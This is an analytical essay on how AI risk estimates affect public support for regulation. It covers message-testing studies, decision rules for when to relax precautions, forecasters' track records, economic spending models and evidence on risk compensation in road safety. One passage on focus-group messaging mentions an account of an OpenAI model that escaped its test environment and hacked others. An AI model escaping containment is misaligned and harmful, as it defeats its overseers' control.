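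*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which aims to mobilise the public on AI risk. In October 2025, the team showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs scored highest, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked as high as fourth of the six themes only among people aged 18 to 24.

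This method ranks messages against one another without a control group, so it cannot measure how persuasive each one is. The test shows that Americans find job losses a better reason to act than extinction, but it does not show that extinction warnings fail, since a message could rank last and still persuade many people.

Warnings of extinction may also persuade people better at the end of a longer argument. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports focus groups from July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals registered their reactions to messages about AI risk. Both sides responded well to a case for safety rules that began with present problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups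 are too small and informal to measure how much such an argument changes opinion.

### Fear, hope and support for rules

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, reports the experiment that most directly connects perceived risk to regulation. In it, 1,200 Americans read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk or, in the control group, none. One article covered only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. Participants then rated the risk from one to seven and said whether they would support a federal agency for AI like the one that approves medicines.

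The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of the people who read it, 9% rated existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. All three articles significantly increased support for regulation relative to the control group. Average support was highest among those who read the hopeful article, but the differences among the three articles were not significant.

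Roniger attributes the hopeful article's success partly to its credibility and partly to its effect on readers, who were more likely to think that regulation would work. Hope need not make people relax, because someone who hears that the danger is real but that precautions can reduce it has a reason to support those precautions. A forecast that the danger is tiny gives no such reason, so the hopeful article's effect is weak evidence about the effect of a reassuring forecast.

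By contrast, the frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt more hopeful were less willing to support a pause. A reassuring message might therefore reduce support for stopping AI development without reducing support for a regulator. Roniger cautions that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Each group also read only one article, so differences between the articles other than emotional tone could explain the results.

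Politics can also weaken the link between how risky people think AI is and whether they support regulating it. Answering a question about the study, Roniger noted that Republicans already saw AI as riskier but were less supportive of regulating it. If they doubt that the government can regulate well, a forecast of higher or lower risk may not change their position.

Other studies report larger effects, but without control groups. Noah Wilson tested a three-minute educational message. Afterward, 79% of respondents said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal AI regulation. People asked whether a message has changed their minds may give the answer they think the researcher wants. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia rated their concern before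 and after reading a story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but an increase measured just after reading may not last or affect how anyone votes.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after they heard a much more alarming message. The event, held at Harvard in March 2026, was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Soares gave a short talk, and then Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. Among the 89 people whose answers before and after could be matched, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies met little interference, rose from 50% to 70%.

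These are changes between broad answer categories, and most people stayed in the same one. Of the 35 who changed category, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. Among people who knew only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and many of them probably shared its concerns. Before the event, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Agreement had little room to grow, so it rose only to 96% after the talk, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may also have led people to give higher estimates afterward.

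Despite these flaws, the Harvard result fits the explanation for the AI Impacts poll. In both cases, people may have moved towards the view they had just heard, which was more alarming than what the typical listener believed at Harvard and less alarming than what the typical respondent believed in the poll. If so, a forecast's effect on the public depends much more on how far it is from what people already believe than on whether its author meant it as a warning.

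### How to test low and high estimates directly

No published experiment appears to have randomly given people low or high estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe and then measured their support for regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead varied the features of proposed rules, such as whether they put safety or innovation first and whether governments or companies wrote them. A registered trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, which Cornell University's research ethics office approved in June 2026, may come closer. Its planned sample is 1,500 people, with 250 in each main group. Groups of that size can reliably detect only changes in support of about 12 percentage points or more.

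A direct test could use two real numbers from the XPT. One group would hear that participants in a forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, another would hear 3%, and a third would hear no number. Both statements are true of some participants. If the researchers called one set of forecasters "superforecasters" and the other "AI experts", they could not tell whether people were reacting to the number or its source. Detecting a five-point change in support for a rule would take about 1,500 people in each group.

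The researchers would also need to know what people believed beforehand, since a 3% risk may alarm one person and reassure another. But asking for an estimate could affect later answers, so they could ask only a random half of the participants. Afterwards, everyone would say whether they supported particular precautions with stated drawbacks, such as a six-month delay to a new medical AI system. Support for "regulation" in general is easy to express and may hardly change. Participants could also divide real money between a charity that works on AI safety and one that works on something else.

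Even a clear fall in support for regulation after people see the lower number would not prove complacency, because a smaller risk does justify less precaution. To distinguish complacency from a reasonable response, the researchers could also vary what people learn about the evidence. Half of each group would hear only about the forecasters' good record on short-term questions. The other half would also hear that nobody can yet check forecasts about 2100, and that the tournament's organisers do not know how to elicit reliable estimates of very small probabilities. If people pay attention to the evidence, support should fall less among those who hear these limitations. An equal fall in both halves would suggest that people were responding to the number without regard to how well founded it was.

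Members of the public do not decide when to release a model or what a safety law requires. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that voters rank AI below many other problems, and that officials and organised interests largely determine policy on issues voters consider minor. Officials may also rely more on a stated probability than voters do, since they have to justify spending and compare risks. Evidence that the public ignores forecasts would therefore not show that officials do too. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that researchers rarely study officials.

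Officials are hard to recruit in large numbers, and an experiment with 300 per group could detect only changes of about 11 percentage points or more. An experiment could collect more data from each official by presenting several fictional AI systems, each with a randomly chosen probability of serious harm. The official would decide whether to allow each system's release, require more tests or delay it.

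The most relevant study of people who build AI is small and did not vary probabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 16% of whom worked in industry. Each read one of four texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a dramatic account of near-term AI progress and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Their concern rose slightly afterwards, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 participants reached the questions after the reading, roughly 22 per text, so the study could have missed even a fairly large effect.

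Researchers could ask AI company staff to recommend a release date for a fictional model. Participants would all read the same safety report, except that the stated chance of a serious accident would be 0.1% for some and 2% for others. The researchers would then record how many weeks of further testing each person requested. About 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and at that rate 300 participants would require 3,000 invitations. Companies could make recruitment easier by running the study internally, but their employees might then give the answer they thought their managers wanted. Staff might also request more testing than they would at work, because a fictional release lacks the rival products and investors that can make a real delay expensive.

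## When relaxing precautions after a low estimate is rational

An experiment can show that people want fewer precautions after they read a low risk estimate. Judging whether that is complacency requires a standard for how much precaution they ought to want, and cost-benefit analysis offers a simple one. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster without the precaution, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes, and *C* the precaution's cost. The precaution prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth keeping when that product exceeds *C*. The break-even probability is *C* / (*r* × *L*).

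Suppose a testing programme costs $10 billion and removes 20% of the risk of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, roughly a third of annual US GDP. The programme breaks even if the probability of the disaster without it is 0.5%.

| Probability of disaster | Expected loss prevented | Decision at a cost of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 billion | Keep |
| 1% | $20 billion | Keep |
| 0.5% | $10 billion | Break-even |
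| 0.3% | $6 billion | Drop |

A government that lowers its risk estimate from 5% to 1% should keep the $10 billion programme, because the estimate is still above the break-even point of 0.5%. If the estimate falls to 0.3%, the government should drop the programme, which would then prevent an expected loss of only $6 billion. Even a small fall from 0.6% to 0.4% can justify a cut, because it crosses the break-even point. Each precaution has its own break-even point, so a lower forecast will usually justify dropping the most expensive or least effective measures and keeping the rest.

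The answer depends heavily on *L* and *r*. If the disaster is human extinction and each of 8.2 billion lives is valued at $1 million, the break-even probability for the same programme falls to about 1 in 164,000. The XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% is more than 600 times higher, so it would not justify dropping the programme. But nobody knows how to remove a fifth of the extinction risk for $10 billion. If the money removed only one ten-thousandth of the risk, the break-even probability would be 1.2%, and the programme would be worth its cost at the AI experts' 3% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%.

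### Doubt about the forecast

So far the government has treated its estimate as exact. Suppose instead that it is 90% confident in the 0.3% figure and sees a 10% chance that the risk is really 5%. The average is 0.9 × 0.3% plus 0.1 × 5%, or 0.77%. At that probability the programme prevents an expected loss of $15.4 billion, so the government should keep it. Most of the average comes from the 5% figure, which the government thinks is probably wrong. The programme would break even with only a 4.3% chance that the higher figure is right.

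Doubt can also be a reason to relax precautions. A government that starts at 1% but comes to think there is a 60% chance that the true figure is 0.01% has an average estimate of 0.41%, and should drop the programme. Doubt tends to raise very low estimates only because they have much more room to rise than to fall. This asymmetry makes the method easy to abuse, since anyone could defend any precaution forever by giving a 10% chance to a frightening number. The probability given to the alternative estimate needs a justification, such as the track record of the people who hold that view.

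### Reasons to relax slowly

A government must also decide when to act. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, described two irreversibilities that affect this decision in opposite ways. Society cannot recover money spent on a regulation, which is a reason to wait for better information before imposing one. It also cannot undo some damage, which is a reason to act before the information arrives. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open *option value*.

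Dropping an existing precaution is often the irreversible step. A company that keeps a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) private can publish them next year, but it cannot take them back once they are published. Suppose the $10 billion programme costs $1 billion a year for ten years, and the government sees a 97% chance that the risk is 0.3% and a 3% chance that it is 5%. The average is 0.44%, below the break-even point, so the simple rule favours dropping the programme today. Now suppose research will reveal the true figure in a year, and the disaster could not happen before then. The table gives the expected cost of each choice, which is the spending on the programme plus the expected loss that it would have prevented.

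| Choice | If nobody can restore the programme | If the government can restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it for all ten years | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Drop it now | $8.8 billion | $6.1 billion |
| Wait a year, then decide | $7.1 billion | $7.1 billion |

Waiting is best if the government can't bring the programme back after dropping it. Otherwise, dropping it now is best, because the government saves a year's costs and can still use what it learns.

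*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models this kind of learning. In the model, sectors of an economy decide when to adopt a powerful technology that may turn out to be harmful, and some of them could not switch back after a disaster. Each quiet year makes a disaster look less likely, so society should adopt slowly at first and speed up once it is fairly sure that none is coming. The reassurance builds gradually. By the model's formula, someone who starts with a 50% belief that the technology is disastrous, and expects such a disaster to take ten years to appear on average, should still hold a 27% belief after ten quiet years.

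Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about a technology at the same rate however widely it uses it. Gans (2025) reverses that assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. If people discover harms only by using AI, faster adoption reveals them sooner, and the case for faster adoption is stronger when people can reverse course. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess outside the real world. Societies can observe those harms and respond to them, but Gans's argument does not apply to extinction because nobody would be left to respond.

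Most real decisions involve both kinds of learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proves that in such cases a regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how fast a company can scale up a technology and revising the cap as evidence arrives. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes something similar for individual systems. The regulator either allows immediate release or requires a controlled trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Under both schemes, regulators relax restrictions in response to new evidence about the technology, and a revised opinion about its risks may not provide any.

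Koh and Sanguanmoo also think that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight. When they wrote in June 2026, more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and building them had taught people a lot. The absence of significant harm is limited evidence against the higher estimates of near-term risk, because a gamble with a 5% chance of disaster still turns out well 19 times in 20.

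### When precautions do harm

Precautions that delay advanced AI can cause more deaths than they prevent. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 600,000 more deaths. The delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.007 percentage points to save that many of the people alive today, on average.

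The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because everyone alive will die without some medical breakthrough. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk, because the patient would be gambling with other people's lives too.

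A precaution can also increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of running an AI model, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause postpones the danger of training but adds months of exposure to the current model. Unless researchers use those months to make later models safer, the pause raises the total risk.

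Gan's numbers show how much the risk depends on safety research. In a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A company could instead put all its computing power into safety research for a time and then follow its original development path late. Because its computing power keeps growing, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, to follow that path, and can spend the rest on safety. This lowers the risk to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The result holds only if safety research reaches a minimum level of productivity, and nobody has measured how productive it is. In the cost-benefit rule, *r* may therefore be a bigger unknown than *p*.

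Because of sunk costs, deciding whether to stop a precaution is different from deciding whether to start one. When society can never recover a policy's cost, the level of harm that justifies action can double under Pindyck's basic formula, for instance with a 4% discount rate and an estimate of the harm that fluctuates by 20% a year without any trend. But money already spent is irrelevant to whether a programme should continue. If the government has spent $8 billion of the $10 billion on laboratories it cannot resell, only $2 billion remains to be saved, and the break-even probability falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. A forecast of 0.3%, which would have been a good reason not to start the programme, would then be a bad reason to stop it.

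### How far the forecasters have earned trust

How much a government should doubt a low forecast depends partly on the forecasters' record. Before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

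Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which counts in favour of the XPT's published medians.

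The experts underestimated AI progress less than the superforecasters did. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
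| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Anyone who had trusted the two groups equally should now trust the experts more on AI progress. But all four outcomes reflect the same advance in language models, so they provide much less evidence than four independent tests would. The superforecasters' caution helped them on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

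A forecaster who underestimated the speed of AI progress and was surprised by the olympiad result could still be right that people will keep AI under control. But estimates of speed and danger are connected. The superforecasters in the XPT's follow-up survey raised their extinction estimate more than fourfold when they had to assume human-level AI by 2070, so their original estimate was low partly because they expected slow progress.

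Superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than they did in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in a LEAP survey from April and May 2026, superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months by about twice as much as experts had. If human-level AI arrives this century, the median superforecaster now expects it in 2047, three years before the median expert does. Even these forecasts may underestimate the pace of progress. The median superforecaster predicted that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take a person 3.5 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, an Anthropic model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. A minister who quotes the XPT's 0.38% today is using a figure from 2022, when superforecasters expected much slower progress.

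None of this shows which group is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk, and 38 questions were too few to settle the matter. Ruling out a 3% chance of a type of disaster on each occasion, with 95% confidence, would take about 100 independent occasions without one. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

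On the current record, a government has no good reason to accept the superforecasters' figure and ignore the experts'. If it weights the two equally, its estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 is about 1.7%, more than four times the superforecasters' median.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

Some critics would discard both figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but argue that governments should not act on the results. An insurer can justify a probability with records of similar drivers, but extinction caused by AI resembles no past event. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike from records of small impacts and physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance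 will develop. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and the XPT participants' judgements differed by a factor of 100 or more.

A good track record does not solve the problem, because ordinary scoring rules barely penalize errors about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who differs only in never giving a probability below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident of telling them apart with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that it can't justify a restriction with a guess that nobody can check.

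Almost all of this applies to low estimates too. The superforecasters' 0.38% is no better supported by past cases or theory than the experts' 3%. The objection to imposing a test because of a probability nobody can justify holds equally for abolishing one.

Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to think that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and within the AI safety community a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. They add that one popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to an event that then occurs, so an uncertain forecaster should lean upwards. This last reason is weak for the XPT, which used reciprocal scoring for its long-run forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would trust superforecasters if they had to choose one group, because earlier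 research found that superforecasters outperform subject experts, but the XPT's short-run results do not support that preference.

Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They argue that because advocates use high estimates to justify restrictions, the burden of proof falls on the advocates. This is a principle about who must justify a policy, and it is not evidence that the risk is small. It applies most strongly to measures that limit people's freedom, such as a ban on publishing model weights, and only weakly to publicly funded safety research or a company's own testing. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger.

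One recommendation to governments is to choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A government that followed it would have little reason to relax its precautions after a low forecast, because its policies would not have depended on a high forecast.

### How much economists would spend

Other researchers calculate with the numbers while accepting that they are rough. The economist Charles Jones starts from US agencies' value of about $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per person. The right amount to spend also depends on how much risk the money can remove. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, of which at most half is avoidable.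 He also assumes that spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the avoidable part.

On those assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%, and at 0.1% it falls to zero. To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, including initial risks from zero to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. These results give no weight to future generations.

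A low forecast can justify spending much less on reducing AI risk, or nothing. With the baseline values in Jones's model, optimal spending is zero when the risk is below about 0.24% over ten years, or about 0.2% over twenty. In the twenty-year version, a government that fully believed the XPT superforecasters' 0.03% for extinction by 2050 would spend nothing, while one that believed the AI experts' 1.1% would spend about 11% of GDP a year. A government averaging the two forecasts would have to give the experts' figure a weight of roughly one in six to justify any spending. Disasters short of extinction and concern for future generations would both strengthen the case for spending.

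Effectiveness matters as much as probability here. If mitigation worked only a fifth as well as Jones assumes, the best amount to spend on it would be zero even at a 1% risk. A government could then be right to cut a safety budget even if it didn't believe that AI is safe.

Other economic work mostly supports high spending on safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety, and that if nobody can remove the risk entirely, society may do better not to build such AI. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes, whatever one thinks about future generations. But Jones found in an earlier paper that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer.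 So economists using similar methods can disagree about whether to build the technology and still agree that governments spend too little on making it safe.

### A test for complacency

Five questions separate a justified relaxation from a complacent one.

1. Does the estimate cover the harm that the precaution is meant to prevent, over the right period? A forecast about extinction says little about whether to keep a test for cyberattacks. The estimate must also describe the risk without the precaution.
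2. After allowing for doubt about the forecast, is the expected loss that the precaution prevents smaller than the cost still to be paid?
3. If the decision is hard to reverse, is the saving from acting now worth more than what a delay would teach?
4. If the decision is reversible, is someone watching for signs that the risk has grown, with the power to restore the precaution in time?
5. Would the same decision-makers have tightened precautions if an equally well-supported forecast had been high?

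Whether relaxing a precaution is rational depends on what people knew when they decided, not on whether the disaster later happens. A government acts reasonably if it drops a $10 billion programme after good evidence puts the risk at 0.3%. But it is complacent for a company to abandon its only test for a dangerous ability because a minister called the risk "low".

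## How people offset safety measures by taking more risk

For cost-benefit analysis, engineers usually estimate how much risk a precaution removes by assuming that people will behave as they did before. That estimate is too high when people respond by taking more risk, such as driving faster with better brakes. This response is called risk compensation, and the *offset* is the share of a measure's expected benefit that it cancels. If a measure should cut a risk by 20% and the offset is 25%, the real cut is 15%. At an offset of 100% the measure does not change the risk, and above that it increases the risk, by 10% at an offset of 150%. An offset can also be negative, because fastening a seat belt might remind a driver of crashes and encourage more careful driving.

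Most of the evidence comes from road traffic, because governments have often changed the rules for cars and drivers and counted deaths before and after.

### Two theories of why drivers take more risk

Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts that in the mid to late 1960s the US government made seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels compulsory in new cars. The economist Sam Peltzman argued that economic theory gave reasons to expect these measures to save fewer lives than engineers had predicted. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) explains his model, in which drivers want what he called driving intensity, which includes speed and thrills, but more intensity raises their chance of dying. Safety equipment makes crashes less deadly,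 so driving faster adds less risk than before, and a rational driver speeds up.

Suppose a driver has a 10 in 100,000 chance of dying on the road each year, and new equipment would cut this to 8 if the driver kept driving the same way. Instead, the driver speeds up a little and ends at 8.5. This offsets 25% of the expected reduction, but the driver is still safer than before and also saves time. Peltzman's model predicts some offset but not its size. It also predicts more danger for pedestrians, who face faster cars without the equipment's protection.

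Peltzman tested this with US accident data from 1947 to 1972. He related death rates before the rules to factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers, then projected death rates without the rules. The actual death rate was no lower than the projection. Pedestrian deaths and accidents that damaged property had increased, as one would expect if people were driving less carefully. Peltzman was most confident that safety regulation "has not affected the highway death rate", a result reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). A longer version, Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), makes the weaker claim that the evidence is "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

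The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further. In his theory of *risk homeostasis*, each person has a target level of risk, which depends on what they expect to gain from risky and safe behaviour. They take more risk when life feels safer than the target and less when it feels more dangerous. Wilde (2011), in *Safety Incentive Programmes*, compares this to a thermostat. Opening a window cools a room for a while, but the heating brings it back to the set temperature. Similarly, better brakes can lower the accident rate only until drivers adjust. In the example above, Wilde would expect the driver's risk to return to 10 in 100,000.

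Peltzman's model implies that a regulator should subtract the offset from a rule's expected benefit, and may still find the rule worthwhile. But if Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis is right, rules about equipment are useless in the long run, and governments should try to make people want to be safer. Wilde favours using rewards to do this. One German scheme paid professional drivers 350 marks for every half-year without an accident that was their fault. Direct accident costs fell by more than two-thirds in the first year and remained that low for over three decades. This result doesn't show that Wilde is right, because the rational drivers in Peltzman's model would respond to a bonus too.

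### Seat belts

Peltzman's finding of a complete offset did not hold up well. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) disputed his analysis, and critics found that his model failed to predict death rates even for the years before regulation. Robert Crandall and John Graham extended the data to 1981 and accounted for changes such as heavier cars and more driving on motorways. Vrolix reports that they found some evidence of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved inside cars.

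Seat-belt laws provided better tests because different places adopted them at different times. Andrew Harvey and James Durbin estimated that after Britain's law took effect in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They did not rule out other causes for the increases. William Evans and John Graham studied all 50 US states from 1975 to 1987 and found that belt laws cut deaths inside cars by about 8%. In states where police could fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else, pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7%.

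These percentages make the offset look larger than it is, because far more people die inside cars than outside them. The United States had roughly 35,000 deaths a year among car occupants and 5,000 among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. An 8% fall in the larger group saves 2,800 lives, while an 8.7% rise in the smaller one adds 435 deaths. Even if belts caused all of those extra deaths, they would offset only about a sixth of the lives saved.

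Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), questioned whether wearing seat belts makes people drive less carefully. They used figures for actual belt use in every state between 1983 and 1997, whereas most earlier researchers knew only whether a state had a law. States with higher belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, possibly because people buckle up more where driving is dangerous. To account for this, Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time and looked at the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. They found that a 10% increase in belt use cut occupant deaths by about 1.3% and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among other people.

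*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* gives an imprecise estimate for people outside cars. Its data are compatible with anything from a 2.8% fall to a 2% rise in their deaths for an increase in belt use that saves roughly 460 lives a year inside cars. A 2% rise would mean about 100 more deaths a year, so the data allow an offset of about a fifth but not one near 100%. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and colleagues, 2023) later added 22 years of data and found that laws letting police stop drivers just for being unbelted were associated with 5 to 9% fewer occupant deaths. FORRT's atlas of replications records it as a successful replication of the earlier study.

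Cohen and Einav also found that seat belts saved fewer lives than the US government had predicted. They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the official figure was 5,536. If riskier driving explained the whole gap, it would have cancelled 46% to 73% of the predicted benefit. But riskier driving should also have killed more pedestrians, and they found no clear sign of that, so the official prediction was probably too high. A smaller benefit than expected is therefore weak evidence of risk compensation unless someone has also observed the riskier behaviour.

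### Anti-lock brakes

Researchers in Munich observed drivers offsetting a safety measure by taking more risk. Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking, which helps the driver steer during hard braking and usually shortens the stopping distance. One forecast was that fitting them to every German car would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes. Bernhard Biehl, Michael Aschenbrenner and Georg Wurm randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes and recorded accidents from 1981 to 1983. Without random assignment, cautious or reckless drivers might have chosen one type of car.

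The two groups had about the same number of accidents. Some types became rarer with the new brakes and others more common, and the drivers seemed to take less care on snow and ice. *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, an account of the project, identifies six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher, noted that the extra crashes were milder than the ones the brakes prevented. His *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) therefore puts the offset close to 100% for the number of crashes but lower for the harm they did.

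American drivers did not react the same way. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) measured the speeds of passing cars and found no sign that anti-lock brakes made people drive faster. In another experiment, NHTSA gave people instrumented cars for two months, one with anti-lock brakes and one without, and the type of brake made no significant difference to how they drove. Taxi drivers may have more to gain from compensating, since they earn more by driving faster, and they have all day to learn what their brakes can do. Sagberg and colleagues (1997) also studied taxis in *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* and found that those with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely.

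Smaller experiments show that the offset can be large when drivers feel the difference directly. Evans and Robert Herman asked drivers waiting at a junction to say when they would still cross in front of an approaching car. A car with faster acceleration gave the drivers an extra half-second of safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which offset 74% of the gain.

### Masks and vaccines

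During the COVID-19 pandemic, some officials feared that people in masks would stop keeping their distance. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports that people stood closer to a masked partner, but that the compensation was "at best partial". Gyula Seres and colleagues found the opposite in Berlin in 2020. People queuing outside shops kept further away from an experimenter who wore a mask, possibly because they took the mask as a sign that the wearer wanted more space.

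The human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine protects against a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer, and some parents worried that it would encourage teenagers to have riskier sex. Leah Smith and colleagues (2015) followed about 260,000 girls in Ontario, comparing those born just before and just after the cut-off date for a free school vaccination programme. About 6% became pregnant or caught another sexually transmitted infection. The study found no evidence that vaccination increased that share. The best estimate was a 4% relative decrease, with a plausible range from a 19% decrease to a 14% increase. Because eligibility depended on birth date, differences between cautious and adventurous families are unlikely to explain the result.

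Some health researchers would abandon the idea of risk compensation altogether. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on drugs that prevent HIV infection, criticises colleagues for relying on a concept whose best-known early finding, Peltzman's, turned out to be wrong. Abandoning it goes too far, because the Munich study and the junction experiment do not depend on Peltzman's data.

### Why full homeostasis has little support

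Wilde's theory requires a 100% offset every time, at least in the long run. Evans compared 24 changes to traffic systems and found offsets ranging from below zero to above 100%. When American states repealed their motorcycle helmet laws, for instance, deaths rose by about as much as one would expect if riders had not changed their behaviour.

The risk that drivers accept also varies far too much to fit Wilde's theory. Per mile travelled, Americans were more than nine times as likely to die on some rural roads as on urban motorways, and more than ten times as likely to die in 1921 as in 1988. The theory concerns risk per hour or per person, but Evans calculated that converting the figures to those measures could not remove such large differences. American road deaths per person also fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012.

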